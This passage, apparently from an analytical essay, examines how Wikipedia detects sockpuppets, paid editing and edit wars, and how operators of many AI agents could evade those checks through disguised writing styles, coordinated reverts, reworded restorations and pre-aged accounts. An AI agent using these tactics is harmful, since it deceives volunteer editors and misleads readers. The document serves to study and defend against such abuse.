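This is approximate, because the published scores are averages over many cases, some with a few dozen edits and some with thousands. But the true numbers would have to be very different for the result in the last row to be acceptable. Wikimedia's researchers gave the same warning in 2020, when most studies still tested their models on samples that were half sockpuppets. Their own tool only listed accounts similar to one already under suspicion, and a CheckUser then judged whether the same person ran them. Wikimedia paused the tool's deployment in 2023.

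The model scores single edits, but investigators judge whole accounts, so they can combine evidence from several edits. If the model's errors were independent, an account that started with a 1% chance of being a sockpuppet would have a 78% chance after the model flagged four out of four of its edits. In practice the errors aren't independent, because the model will repeatedly flag an honest editor whose edit summaries happen to resemble the suspect's.

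### What AI agents would change

All of these methods rely on a person having habits that are hard to drop. The operator of a hundred AI agents can give each one its own habits. One agent can write long, fussy edit summaries, another can write "fix typo" in lower case, and a third can use a different language model. Raszewski and De Kock did not test their model on edit summaries that a language model had written or disguised, and they list this as future work. They cite earlier research in which people who tried to hide their writing style easily got past the usual methods. An agent can be told to hide its style in one line of its instructions, without the concentration those people needed.

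The opposite mistake, linking accounts run by different people, may be more common. Two strangers who let the same model write their edit summaries can sound more alike than any two people writing their own, and an investigator could take them for one person. In October 2025, The Signpost reported that edits by accounts blocked for using language models were doubling about every 100 days, a rate that would multiply them about twelvefold in a year. Most of those accounts were probably unrelated. To show that one person runs several accounts, investigators would need evidence that doesn't come from the model, such as the same unusual goal or the same invented source.

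Technical evidence has a similar problem, because the address of a rented server identifies only the hosting company. The agents that coordinated on a small German wiki in 2026 were traced to a single cloud provider, but that didn't show who was running them. In April 2026, Wikimedia's engineers began to store new evidence. Wikimedia Phabricator's *CheckUser* task covers a score for the likelihood that a request came from a browser and not a script, along with "fingerprints" of how the software set up its connection. These should expose an agent that edits through a simple script. An agent that operates an ordinary browser would probably pass for a person, and unrelated operators who use the same agent software may leave the same fingerprint.

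To win an argument on one article, an operator needs several agents to edit it, and investigators can then ask why accounts with nothing else in common all support the same sentence. This evidence doesn't depend on writing style or IP addresses. But an operator who wants to plant one small falsehood in each of a thousand articles can give every agent its own pages, and the shared-page method that connected 59% of the known groups would then find no links between the accounts.

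Better AI might help investigators regain the advantage, since it can connect accounts run by the same person. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. They removed the links and other direct identifiers, then asked an AI agent to identify each user from a summary of their posts. The agent named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave up on the other 87. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

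Those users had never tried very hard to hide. In a harder test, which matched people across film communities on Reddit, the researchers' system found only 2.8% of the matches at 99% precision. In most of the experiments, every account also had a match to find, an advantage Wikipedia's investigators don't have.

The clues in these experiments were mostly personal details, such as a job, a city or an old university. An AI agent has no such details to reveal unless its operator invents them, and the operator can invent different ones for each account. So this technology would probably expose a careful human volunteer sooner than a careful swarm of AI agents. Losing anonymity would be serious for an editor who writes about a dangerous government, and anyone can run the search, not just a CheckUser bound by a privacy policy.

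### Why a website can't just count people

Computer scientists call it a Sybil attack when one party poses as many. Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, studied networks that protect data by storing copies on several strangers' computers. This fails if those computers are all the same machine. Douceur proved that without a trusted authority to vouch for identities, one party can pose as many except under conditions that no large network could meet.

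A newcomer could try to prove that it is a separate party by performing a task that uses up scarce resources, such as solving a hard puzzle. But a party with 50 times the computing power of the weakest honest member can solve 50 puzzles and claim 50 identities. The tests also have to take place at the same time, because otherwise a single machine can pass one after another, each under a new name, without limit.

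The other way is to let existing members vouch for new ones. If a new member needs only three of them to vouch, an attacker who gets three false identities accepted can use those to admit any number of others. Even a weak attacker can get many identities accepted if members don't coordinate when they test newcomers. With 99 honest members, the attacker can present a different identity to each group of three, at a different time, and get 33 identities accepted.

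Wikipedia has relied on a weaker protection, the time a person needs to build up a believable account. Agents mostly remove that protection, because one operator can use them to build up accounts one after another or all at once. The limit of six temporary accounts a day per address depends on the outside organizations that hand out network addresses. An operator with 100 addresses could create 600 accounts a day. Douceur warned that when a system depends on an outside authority in this way, an unrelated change can remove its protection. Something similar happened to CheckUser when Chrome began sending less information about itself.

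Investigations are still useful despite the proof, which concerns strangers who know each other only through messages and must decide whether to accept an identity. Wikipedia can accept an account, watch it for years and block it when its behavior shows that the same person runs another account. But it can't assume that ten new accounts that agree belong to ten people.

### Proof of personhood

The obvious remedy is to add the authority that Douceur showed was necessary. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a version meant to protect privacy. A government or another trusted body checks that someone is a real person who hasn't already received a credential from it, and then issues one. The holder can use it to prove to a website that they are a person without revealing who they are. Cryptography gives each website a different pseudonym for the same holder,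 so a site can detect a second account from that holder, but two sites can't work out that their accounts belong to the same person.

If Wikipedia required a separate credential for each account, an operator would need a hundred credentials to run a hundred accounts, and a block would be much harder to escape. The credential would not show who is editing, because a person can give it to an AI agent or rent it out, and a paid editing company could collect credentials from its staff. The number of accounts an operator could run would therefore depend on how many people will lend their credentials, and at what price.

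*A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that ensuring each person gets only one credential takes a manual or in-person process, which is slow and expensive for a large system, and that the issuer must find and cancel lost and stolen credentials. People without identity papers, or without an issuer they can safely approach, would be shut out. An editor who fears their government is unlikely to want to ask it for permission to edit, however good the cryptography is. A strict system would also prevent anyone from having two accounts, although Wikipedia lets editors keep a second one for their safety.

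Wikipedia's volunteers are wary even of the identity data that the site already holds. The Signpost reported that when Wikimedia Foundation staff used CheckUser for safety assessments in 2025, this led to a dispute and a public statement from the Arbitration Committee. Requiring a credential for every edit would go much further and end editing without an account as it now exists. The case for credentials is stronger where Wikipedia decides by counting votes, as in elections to the Arbitration Committee. A hundred fake voters could change the result without writing anything that others could check, and if only voting required a credential, editors who didn't want one could still edit.

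## Hidden paid editing and the duty to disclose

A credential could show that a person is behind an account, but not who is paying that person. Since June 2014, Wikipedia's terms of use have required anyone who edits for pay to name their employer, their client and any other relevant affiliation. *Reaching six million articles is great, but we need a moratorium* (Smallbones, 2020) reports that 79% of the 1,389 editors who voted on the change supported it.

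### What paid editors have to do

If a drug company hires an agency to work on its article, the agency's writer has to disclose the names of both the company and the agency. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Terms of use/FAQ on paid contributions without disclosure* explains that the writer can do this on a user page, a talk page or in the edit summary. It advises editors to warn people who break the rule and to block them only if necessary. The rule is broad enough to catch well-meaning people, and The Signpost predicted in 2014 that the foundation would have to enforce it selectively.

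A separate guideline strongly discourages paid editors from changing articles themselves and asks them to propose changes on the talk page, so that a volunteer can decide. In 2013, a BP press officer using the name "Arturo at BP" proposed text this way for the company's article, including the part about its environmental record. Volunteers accepted so much of it that, by some estimates, BP had written as much as 44% of the article. Critics complained that readers would never know the text came from BP. A Munich court had pointed out in 2012, in a case about covert advertising on the German Wikipedia, that few readers open the pages where disclosures appear.

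Disclosure therefore mostly helps other editors, who learn which edits to check carefully. *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (2026), which tests AI agents on investigative tasks, includes a case in which an account affiliated with a drug company changes the description of a well-sourced antitrust fine to a "negotiated agreement". The new sentence reads well, so the clue that it needs checking is the account's affiliation.

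### Wiki-PR

The 2014 rule came out of a scandal over Wiki-PR, a company that told customers it built and managed Wikipedia pages for more than 12,000 people and companies. *Wiki-PR's extensive network of clandestine paid advocacy exposed* (The ed17, 2013) reports that the company charged about $500 for an article in 2011 and $2,000 or more by 2013, plus $99 a month to watch the page for unwelcome changes. Freelancers did much of the writing, for $9 an hour according to one anonymous post on a job-review site.

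Freelancers were also hard to catch with CheckUser because they worked from many different networks. The company's writers varied their editing habits and drafted articles on personal pages before moving them into the encyclopedia, which kept the articles off the list volunteers used to check new ones.

To make clients look important, the company planted articles on content farms and other sites that accept almost anything, then cited those articles on Wikipedia. It kept using the same sites, so investigators could find more of its work by searching for them. At least one citation presented a page from CNN's section for amateur contributors as CNN's own reporting.

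Simon Owens, a reporter at the Daily Dot, emailed a few dozen businesses whose articles came from the suspect accounts. Four replied, and all four said they had hired Wiki-PR, confirming the company's link to the accounts. By then, volunteers had put a lot of work into the investigation. According to Owens's article, quoted in Macdrifter's *The Battle to Destroy Wikipedia's Largest Sock Puppet Army* (2013), more than 50 people had made over 900 edits to the investigation's talk page, and they had confirmed 323 sockpuppets and suspected 84 more.

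Some of those accounts may have belonged to someone else. International Business Times reported in November 2013 that Morning277, the account volunteers named the case after, might not have been Wiki-PR's. Jordan French, a founder of Wiki-PR, said the company paid hundreds of editors who were "real people and not sockpuppets". If so, many of them were probably meatpuppets, real people recruited to support one side. Wikipedia forbids those too.

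Administrators blocked more than 250 accounts. In October 2013, editors banned the company's owners, employees and contractors, along with anyone else paid to edit for it or its founders. The foundation's lawyers then sent a cease-and-desist letter. They had to rely on the terms of use's general ban on fraud and misrepresenting one's affiliations, because the terms did not yet require paid editors to disclose anything.

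The bans did little harm to the founders' business. French and the other founder, Darius Fisher, had started a second firm, Status Labs, in 2012. Editors extended the ban to Status Labs, but the firm declared revenue of over $7 million for 2017, Smallbones reports. In December 2019 the Wall Street Journal documented the firm's work on Wikipedia articles about several clients, including Theranos, the failed blood-testing company. One client said he had paid $4,000 to $5,000 a month.

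The Wikimedia Foundation told The Signpost in January 2020 that it planned no action. Editors then voted 100 to 2 to ask the Foundation to enforce the terms of use, according to The Signpost's *The ball is in your court* (2020). Status Labs was still in business in October 2026, with Fisher as chief executive, according to Everything-PR's *Status Labs* (2026). The blocks evidently took away little that the company couldn't replace, though its survival doesn't show that it still edits Wikipedia.

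### Orangemoody

In the next large case, a ring of accounts exploited the subjects of rejected drafts and deleted articles. New editors can submit a draft article for review, and volunteers reject many drafts about small businesses as too promotional. The ring searched for these drafts and for deleted articles, then contacted the people they were about. It offered to publish the article for a fee, often hundreds of pounds, and then to protect it from deletion. Some members posed as administrators. In a few cases, the account asking for money was the one that had rejected the draft.

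Volunteers spent two months tracing the ring's accounts and named the case Orangemoody after the first one they uncovered. On August 31, 2015, they announced that they had found 381 accounts. In one respect, the ring was easier to expose than an ordinary paid editing firm such as Wiki-PR, whose satisfied customers had a reason to keep its work secret. The ring had to approach strangers, and the businesses it extorted had a reason to complain and an email to use as evidence.

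Administrators blocked the accounts and deleted more than 200 of the articles, so some of the ring's victims lost both their money and the article they had paid for. The deletions may have made other businesses warier of paying. But nobody seems to have publicly identified the people behind the accounts, who could have started again under new names.

### Can software spot paid work?

Both investigations took months of volunteers' time, so researchers have tried to automate the first step. The best-known attempt is *Detecting Undisclosed Paid Editing in Wikipedia* (Joshi, Spezzano and colleagues, 2020). *Automatic detection of covert paid editing; Wiki Workshop 2020* (Bayer, 2020) describes the data, which included 1,006 known paid accounts from 23 past sockpuppet investigations and 98 more that the researchers had identified by hand. For comparison, they used articles that other new editors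 had started in March 2019, after checking that those editors did not seem to be paid.

They gave standard machine-learning programs simple facts about each article, such as how many categories it was in, and about its author, such as the average time between edits. One of the most useful facts was the share of an author's edits that changed fewer than 10 bytes, or roughly ten characters. A new account needs about ten edits before it can create an article directly, so paid editors tend to make ten trivial edits and then post the advertisement.

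Given a paid article and an ordinary one, the system scored the paid one higher 98% of the time. Its precision, averaged over different thresholds, was 91%. It did better than ORES, which was not designed to detect paid editing. A later version analyzed an author's edits in sequence and beat earlier methods with as few as two edits.

These results may not hold up in real use. In a comment under Bayer's article, SmartSE, the editor who compiled the dataset, wrote that the system classified half of new articles as paid when they last tried it, but that it might have improved since. Even if one in ten of those articles was paid work, at most one in five of the flags would have been right. Bayer also suggested that a program trained on 23 investigations may mostly learn the habits of a few firms.

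Paid editors can also change their habits. An editor who had worked on such cases noted on Wikimedia Phabricator that many paid editors had learned to avoid quick deletion by asserting that their subject was important and citing many poor sources. Another editor, Bri, who had supplied data for the 2020 study, thought that firms with rich clients probably adapt to every new technique, while the cheaper operators who produce most of the spam can't, at least not quickly. If so, a detector would still save time by catching the crude cases. AI agents would weaken this argument, since even a cheap operator could tell an agent to vary the size and timing of its edits.

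### Recent cases

In August 2025, an editor's investigation exposed about 200 accounts that had promoted the composer David Woodard in 335 languages over more than a decade. Volunteers deleted over 300 articles. It is unclear whether anyone was paid.

A case that became public in January 2026 shows how a paying client can stay hidden even after a ban. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that Portland Communications, a London public relations firm, had outsourced edits for clients including the state of Qatar. According to Briefly's *Prominent PR firm accused of commissioning favourable changes to Wikipedia pages*, the Bureau said it had evidence of such edits from 2016 to 2024. Portland said it did not endorse editing Wikipedia and that its current staff don't do it. In 2012, a British MP found edits from Portland's own offices, including one that removed an embarrassing nickname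 for a client's beer. A firm that uses subcontractors can avoid being caught that way.

Volunteers had found some of the accounts on their own. U.S. Right to Know's *PR firm linked to Gates-backed AGRA edited Wikipedia to remove criticism* quotes the Bureau as saying that Wikipedia banned a network of 26 sockpuppets on suspicion of paid editing. But it took reporters, who spoke to former Portland employees, to connect edits to the firm and its clients. Many of the changes were small. Alberto Fittarelli, a researcher quoted in Citizen Lab's *London PR Firm Rewrites Wikipedia for Governments and Billionaires* (2026), says such edits make a story seem credible because people hardly notice them.

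### Whose agent is it?

The disclosure rule already applies to anyone who is paid to edit and uses an AI agent to do the work. It is less clear what should happen when nobody is paid specifically for the edits, as when the owner of a small company tells an agent to improve the company's article. The agent earns nothing, but it serves the owner's interest as much as a hired writer would.

An account that says only "I am an AI" tells editors how it produces text, but not whom it works for. TomWikiAssist said it was an AI when a volunteer asked. To judge a change to an article about a drug company, editors would need to know whether the agent's operator works for that company, a competitor or neither. If the work came through agencies or subcontractors, they would also need to know the original client. Technical identifiers could link an agent to its operator, but they would not reveal the operator's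 customers.

Editors would benefit from seeing the instructions too. Two agents might work for the same company, one told to update its sales figures and the other to make its lawsuits less prominent. A human employee can't list everything the boss has hinted at, but an agent's instructions exist as text that the operator could publish. Editors could then compare them with the edits and spot a problem if, for example, an agent whose stated task is to repair dead links removes a paragraph about a fine. But an operator could publish a false version, and even a careful agent might favor its operator without being told to.

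People who would be embarrassed to be caught are the most likely to disclose honestly. Eleven large public relations firms promised in June 2014 to follow Wikipedia's rules, and a company like BP has good reasons to put its name on its requests. The operator of an anonymous agent has much less to lose. If editors treat disclosed agents with suspicion and fail to notice undisclosed ones, operators even have a reason not to disclose.

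### What a covert campaign would cost

*"As many as 5%" of new English Wikipedia articles* (Bayer, 2024) covers a study that found significant AI-generated content in up to 5% of 2,909 English articles created in August 2024. Most of the editors who created those articles may have had no commercial motive.

A client who paid a firm like Wiki-PR $2,000 for an article was mainly paying for someone who knew how to get it past Wikipedia's volunteers and keep it there. If a freelancer took ten hours at $9 an hour, the writing cost only $90, so cheaper writing would not have saved much. A capable AI agent could give the client that knowledge, probably for a few dollars' worth of computing, and could watch the page day and night without a $99 monthly fee. Campaigns that were never worth $2,000, such as one by a restaurant owner with a grudge against a rival, would become affordable.

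Extortion would also take less work. The Orangemoody ring had to search for rejected drafts and write to their subjects, and AI agents could do both for every draft that volunteers reject.

An operator who replaces freelancers with agents also has fewer people who might reveal the paid editing. One of Wiki-PR's workers complained publicly about being told not to mention that the work was for hire, and the Bureau's case against Portland relied partly on former employees.

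### Evidence that would still exist

A firm that sells covert editing has to find customers, whether people or AI agents do the writing. Wiki-PR sent thousands of unsolicited emails, and its head of sales named new clients on Twitter. Clients also advertise for editors. In 2014, the options trader Banc de Binary offered more than $10,000 on a freelancers' site for "crisis management" of its Wikipedia article. In 2020, French volunteer editors posed as customers and shut down more than 200 accounts, about 80 of which they linked to public relations firms, according to The Signpost's *2019 Picture of the Year, 200 French paid editing accounts blocked* (2020). Posing as customers should also work on a firm whose writers are all AI agents.

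Some editors want to ban paid editing altogether. One of them commented under Smallbones's article that freelancing sites such as Upwork had promised to remove advertisements for Wikipedia work if Wikipedia's terms forbade paid editing. Removing the advertisements would make it harder to hire writers, but investigators would also lose advertisements they can now read.

Payments also leave records. In 2024, a city commissioner in Oregon spent $6,400 of public money on a consultant and other help to change their Wikipedia article, and the city's auditor found that this broke campaign finance rules. Private companies' invoices are harder to get, but a lawsuit can reveal them or an unhappy accountant can leak them.

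A company that runs its own agents doesn't need to advertise for editors or hire an agency, so investigators would have to start from the edits, as they did with Wiki-PR. Whoever ran the agents had to give them written instructions, and the AI company or the cloud provider may have kept a copy. Investigators could use that copy to prove who was responsible, but volunteers can't demand it, so they would need a leak, a court order or a cooperative provider.

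## Edit wars: limits on reverting and on who may edit a page

Some of Wikipedia's defenses work without anyone finding out who runs an account or who pays for its edits. If two sides keep undoing each other's changes to an article, administrators can act against whoever reverts too often, or temporarily stop most people from editing it.

Wikipedians call such a fight an edit war. The worst ones are usually about subjects people already disagree on, such as the Liancourt Rocks, islets claimed by both South Korea and Japan. Serious wars are uncommon. In *Edit wars in Wikipedia*, Sumi, Yasseri and colleagues (2011) estimated that about 24,000 of the English edition's 3 million articles, less than 1%, were controversial in late 2009.

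### How often an editor may revert

The main limit is the three-revert rule, which forbids an editor from making more than three reverts on one page within 24 hours. An editor who breaks it can expect a block of at least a day. Wikipedia's page on edit warring defines a revert as any edit that undoes someone else's work in whole or in part, even if it's a different sentence each time. Several edits in a row count as one revert. The limit applies to the person, so using a second account doesn't raise it. Editors aren't entitled to three reverts a day, and administrators can block them for fewer. A fourth revert just after the 24 hours are up usually counts as edit warring too.

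Reverts of obvious vandalism don't count toward the limit, and neither do reverts of edits that a blocked person makes through another account. Without these exceptions, a vandal could use up a patroller's three reverts in a few minutes.

On some articles the limit is one revert a day. Most of these articles cover what Wikipedia calls contentious topics, subjects such as the Arab–Israeli conflict that the Arbitration Committee has designated because editors persistently fight over them. A single administrator can ban an editor from one of these subjects or put a page under special rules, whereas a ban elsewhere normally requires a community discussion. Under one of the special rules, called "consensus required", nobody may restore a reverted change until editors agree to it on the talk page.

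Wikipedia's software doesn't enforce the limits on reverting. An editor has to notice the fourth revert and report it, and an administrator has to check the page's history.

### Who may edit the page

The software itself enforces page protection, by refusing an edit or holding it back. The table shows the main levels in Wikipedia's protection policy. An account that reaches the 30 days and 500 edits in the third row becomes "extended confirmed". The software normally grants that status automatically, but according to Wikipedia's rough guide to extended confirmed protection, administrators can also grant it by hand, usually to the second account of someone who already has it.

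| Level | Who can change what readers see | What a new AI agent would need |
|---|---|---|
| Pending changes | Anyone, but edits by new and logged-out editors wait for a reviewer | A reviewer's approval, or an account four days old with 10 edits |
| Semi-protection | Accounts at least four days old with 10 edits | Four days and 10 edits |
| Extended confirmed protection | Accounts at least 30 days old with more than 500 edits | 30 days and just over 500 edits |
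| Full protection | Administrators | To become an administrator |

Administrators choose a protection level based on who is causing the trouble. According to Wikipedia's page for protection requests, they use full protection to stop edit wars between several people. They mostly use semi-protection and pending changes against vandalism by new and logged-out editors, and turn to extended confirmed protection when semi-protection has failed. Wikipedia's page on pending changes recommends it for articles that normally get few edits but are suddenly getting many bad ones.

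Full protection usually freezes an article at its current version, so one side of the edit war temporarily gets its way. The administrator can instead restore a version from before the war, if there is a clear one.

### Measuring how disputed an article is

Someone has to notice an edit war before anyone can stop it, and counting reverts is a poor way to detect one. Sumi and colleagues compared the versions of 40 articles and found 1,754 reverts in the history of the article on Benjamin Franklin and 1,155 in the one on comparisons between Israel and apartheid. Only the second article had an edit war. The Franklin article attracts vandals, and most of its reverts were probably repairs of vandalism.

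The researchers therefore designed a measure, M, that gives more weight to fights between experienced editors:

M = E × the sum of min(Nᵈ, Nʳ) over pairs of editors who have reverted each other

Nʳ is the number of edits the reverting editor has made to the article, and Nᵈ is the number the reverted editor has made. A pair of editors counts only if each has reverted the other at least once, because one-way reverts are a normal part of defending an article. Each pair contributes the smaller of its two numbers, so a pair that includes a vandal with two edits adds only 2, even if the other editor has made 2,000. E is the number of editors who belong to such a pair. The final version of M also leaves out the highest-scoring pair, to avoid mistaking a quarrel between two people for an edit war.

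Suppose four people are fighting over an article. Ann has made 400 edits to it, Ben 300, Cleo 200 and Dev 100. Ann and Dev are on the same side, and both have traded reverts with Ben and Cleo. As pairs, Ann and Ben score 300, Ann and Cleo score 200, and Dev scores 100 with Ben and 100 with Cleo. Without the top pair, Ann and Ben, the scores add up to 400. Multiplying by the four editors gives an M of 1,600.

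To interpret M, the researchers read random samples of 30 articles at different levels of it. At an M of about 1,000, 18 of the 30 were controversial, and at 5,600, 29 were. In *Dynamics of conflicts in Wikipedia*, Yasseri, Sumi and colleagues (2012) found that only about 12,000 English articles had an M above 1,000, that fewer than 100 were above a million, and that a few editors do most of the fighting.

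Suppose an operator with ten new accounts takes the place of Ben and Cleo. Each account makes three edits to the article and trades reverts with either Ann or Dev, so every pair scores 3. Without the top pair, the other nine add up to 27. There are now 12 editors, so M is 27 × 12, or 324. That's about a fifth of the earlier score and well below the researchers' cutoff of 1,000, although the operator may be doing just as much harm. With 40 accounts, M would rise to 4,914, because both the sum and the number of editors grow, so M may catch a large group of new accounts even though it misses a small one.

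An AI agent could also keep the score at zero by putting the disputed claim back in slightly different words each time. M counts an edit as a revert when it returns the page to exactly the same text as an earlier version, so only Ann's removals would count, and no pair of editors would have reverted each other. The three-revert rule handles this better because it covers partial reversals, and an administrator who reads the page can see that the same claim keeps coming back.

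### When bots revert each other

For years, the main evidence on how automated editors treat each other came from scripted bots. *Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2016) counted reverts between bots in 13 language editions over roughly Wikipedia's first ten years. On the English edition, a bot reverted other bots 105 times on average, while a person reverted other people 3 times. The bot average was 24 on the German edition and 185 on the Portuguese one.

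Bots edit far more than people do. On the English edition, about 0.2% of bots' edits were reverts of other bots, while about 8% of people's edits were reverts of other people. Bots' tendency to revert back seemed more worrying. In 46% of the English pairs where one bot had reverted another, the second had also reverted the first, compared with 9% for people. Some of these exchanges went on for years. Tsvetkova and colleagues concluded that bots built to help an encyclopedia could end up in continuous disagreement.

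Geiger and Halfaker, two researchers with long experience of Wikipedia's bots, thought this was mostly a misreading. In *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (2017), they collected 924,945 reverts between bots from seven language editions and tried to find out what the bots had been doing.

One of their cases concerns the article on relations between Japan and the United States. In February 2009, an editor put spaces around the dash in its title. A bot called Xqbot then updated one of the many pages that exist only to forward readers to the article, so that it pointed to the new title. Later that year, another editor took the spaces out, and a bot called DarknessBot changed the forwarding page back. Both bots were running the same code to update the page after people changed the article's title, but in Wikipedia's database this looks like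 one bot undoing the other's work.

In March 2013, a bot called Addbot reverted 146,614 edits by other bots in under three weeks. It was removing links between language editions that Wikipedia had moved to a central database, and its operator had obtained approval for the job. About 96% of the reverts between bots on articles were maintenance of forwarding pages and links between languages. Geiger and Halfaker estimate that real conflict accounted for about 0.5%, and at most 4%.

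They also found that in 94% of cases the reverted bot never responded on the same page. This doesn't contradict the earlier figure of 46%, because Tsvetkova and colleagues counted two bots as reverting each other if they had done so anywhere in the encyclopedia. Both groups traced most of the reverts to bots that maintained links between languages, and Tsvetkova and colleagues believed that the conflict had since ended.

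A few of the fights were real. In July 2016, a bot that was supposed to add archived copies of dead links malfunctioned and began deleting parts of references, which another bot then repaired. The two bots reverted each other 41 times on one article in four days, and 396 times in all. In its edit summaries, the faulty bot still described its edits as rescuing sources. Volunteers noticed, and the developer switched the bot off and fixed it. A slower fight, over two ways of writing the same link, lasted from April 2010 to October 2012 before anyone dealt with it.

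Anyone who counts reverts between AI agents could mistake routine updates for conflict, since agents that maintain the same pages will often replace each other's out-of-date work. A revert count could also miss real conflict, because two agents with opposing goals can reword each other's paragraphs for weeks without restoring an earlier text. To tell routine updates from conflict, someone has to know what each agent was trying to do.

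Geiger and Halfaker could work that out for most of the reverts they studied because a script uses the same edit summary each time it does the same job. They sorted the reverts with about 60 patterns and checked samples by hand. They also used the bots' public approval requests. An AI agent can write a different summary for every edit, and the summary may be wrong, as the faulty bot's was. An agent that runs without approval also has no public description of its task to compare its edits with.

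Wikipedians had already found and settled every real bot conflict that Geiger and Halfaker examined, usually by talking to the bots' developers. This approach might not work for AI agents. An unapproved agent may answer questions itself, as TomWikiAssist did, but volunteers may not know how to reach its operator, the person who can change its instructions.

### Ten accounts against one editor

Suppose an operator has ten accounts that nobody has linked to each other. One adds a false claim to an article, and an editor removes it. A second account restores the claim, then a third, and the editor removes it each time. The editor has now made three reverts, so when a fourth account restores the claim, the editor cannot revert again until the next day. None of the operator's accounts has made more than one revert, so none is near the limit.

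Together, the ten accounts could make 30 reverts a day. Outlasting them would take 11 editors willing to use all their reverts on the article. The one-revert rule doesn't help, because a single restoration would then beat a lone editor, and outlasting all ten accounts would still take 11 people. Limits like these calm disputes and force people to talk when each account is a different person, but otherwise the side with more accounts wins.

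If investigators link the accounts and an administrator blocks the operator, the editor's further reverts no longer count toward the limit, but the false claim can stay up until then. The editor can also ask other people for help or report the accounts for edit warring as a group, and an administrator may well be suspicious of four new accounts that all keep changing the same sentence.

Restrictions on the page work much better. Full protection stops the operator's accounts no matter how many there are. The "consensus required" rule also applies to everyone, and administrators can block an account the first time it restores the claim without agreement. The operator then has to win the argument on the talk page, where they can again present the ten accounts as ten people.

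A limit on the total number of reverts to a page, such as six a day across all editors, would also hold no matter how many accounts an operator had. But the operator's agents could use up the six reverts and make sure the last one was theirs, so the limit would work only if the page then went back to the version from before the dispute.

Protecting a page also stops the people who would have improved it. An operator who wants an article to stay out of date could start an edit war on purpose to get it protected. Protection also depends on administrators, and the English edition has about 800. If agents started edit wars on a thousand articles on the same day, there would be more wars than administrators. A copy of the page where editors request protection carries a notice asking administrators to help clear a backlog, which built up at ordinary volumes of requests.

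### Thirty days and 500 edits

Extended confirmed protection is a compromise that keeps an article open to experienced editors. Its two conditions affect AI agents very differently.

A person who spends two minutes on each edit needs almost 17 hours to make 500. An AI agent making one edit a minute needs less than nine hours, at almost no cost to its operator. Administrators can remove the status from an account that earned it with pointless edits, so a careful operator would have the agent make 500 useful ones.

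The agent can't shorten the 30 days, so the waiting period is useful against anyone who reacts to the news. If a politician resigns tonight and administrators put extended confirmed protection on the biography, an operator who registers accounts tomorrow can't edit it with them for a month, by which time many readers will have lost interest.

But an operator can prepare a hundred accounts in advance over the same 30 days, with each making about 17 edits a day, a believable number for a hobbyist. Together they would make 50,000 edits, about 1% of what the English edition receives in a month. The delay then matters mainly when the operator loses accounts. An operator who loses one a day to blocks and wants to replace each one has to keep 30 more in preparation at all times, which is a real nuisance for a person but much less of one for software.

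The waiting period might help more if volunteers used it to examine the accounts. When a month-old account starts fighting over an article, CheckUser's records still go back to its first edit.

### What restrictions cost

Every restriction also turns away people who mean well. The simplest is to require an account, which is attractive because logged-out editors commit as much as 97% of the vandalism on Wikipedia, according to estimates cited in *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts* (Hill and Shaw, 2020). Hill and Shaw studied 136 wikis on Wikia, a commercial site now called Fandom, that had suddenly begun to require accounts. They compared each wiki's activity in the eight weeks before the change with its activity in the weeks after.

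In a typical wiki, reverted edits fell from 44 a week to 10, a drop of 77%. But edits that nobody reverted also fell, from 617 to 409, or 34%, so the wiki lost about six good edits for each bad one it avoided. The number of accounts making their first edit rose by 22%, only one or two more a week. People who already had accounts edited less too, perhaps because strangers' additions had been giving them something to correct or build on. Results varied a lot, and the number of good edits seems to have risen in 50 of the wikis.

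The Portuguese Wikipedia, which began to require accounts in October 2020, had better results. Figures on Wikimedia Phabricator show 50% fewer reverts than a year earlier and 85% fewer blocks, with only 3% fewer edits that nobody reverted. Wikimedia's *Impact report for Login Required Experiment on Portuguese Wikipedia* describes the effect on the total number of edits as unclear, but most of the editors who gave their views wanted to keep the requirement. A comparison with the previous year can hide a loss if the site was growing for other reasons. Hill and Shaw avoid most of that problem by looking at the weeks around the change, but the fan sites they studied, about games and television, may not be a good guide to a large encyclopedia.

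Neither result gives much support for requiring accounts to keep out AI agents, which can register in a minute. People unwilling to take the time to register would still leave. If more of the bad edits come from agents, a wiki that requires accounts will lose as many good edits as before and prevent fewer bad ones.

Review before publication seems to have fewer drawbacks. In *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation* (2022), Tran, Champion and colleagues studied 17 language editions that had installed FlaggedRevs, which works like pending changes but usually covers far more articles. Edits by new and logged-out editors stay hidden from most readers until a trusted volunteer approves them, and readers see the last approved version in the meantime.

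The researchers compared the year before each edition installed the system with the year after. Visible bad edits by logged-out editors fell by 1.8 standard deviations, a very large drop. The researchers found no clear change in the total number of edits or in the share that editors reverted, and newcomers were only slightly less likely to come back. Logged-out people may have edited less, but the evidence was too weak to be sure. The method could have missed moderate effects, because it could reliably detect only immediate changes of about 0.4 standard deviations or more.

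How well review works depends on the number of reviewers. The German Wikipedia had 19,994 people who could approve edits, and half of the edits by logged-out editors got a decision within two hours. The Russian Wikipedia had 2,422, and the median wait for such edits was more than 13 days. The Wikimedia Foundation stopped new installations of the review software in 2017 because it had problems and took a lot of work to maintain.

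Many edits from AI agents would make the waits longer. If reviewers can handle 1,000 edits a day and agents raise the number submitted from 900 to 1,200, the backlog grows by 200 a day. After a month, 6,000 edits are waiting, and an honest newcomer's correction takes six days to appear. Readers would still not see the edits in the queue until reviewers accepted them.

Reviewed pages would still be vulnerable, because agents can earn trusted status like anyone else. On the German Wikipedia, the conditions include making 300 edits, at least 30 of them with a comment. Reviewers also look mainly for vandalism and obvious mistakes, so they would probably approve a well-written falsehood.

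## Organized groups and decisions by discussion

When administrators stop an edit war, the dispute moves to the article's talk page, where editors have to reach consensus. Consensus is supposed to depend on arguments, so having more accounts should no longer be enough to win. Organized groups have tried to get around that rule for much of Wikipedia's history, often with a different real person behind each account.

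### From disagreement to decision

Wikipedia's editors reach most consensus without discussion, because the consensus policy treats an edit as agreed until somebody disputes or reverts it. After a dispute or revert, editors discuss the edit. If they get stuck, one of them can open a request for comment, which invites people from the rest of the site to answer a stated question. Many answer with "support" or "oppose" and give their reasons. After 30 days a bot removes the notice, whether or not the discussion has settled anything.

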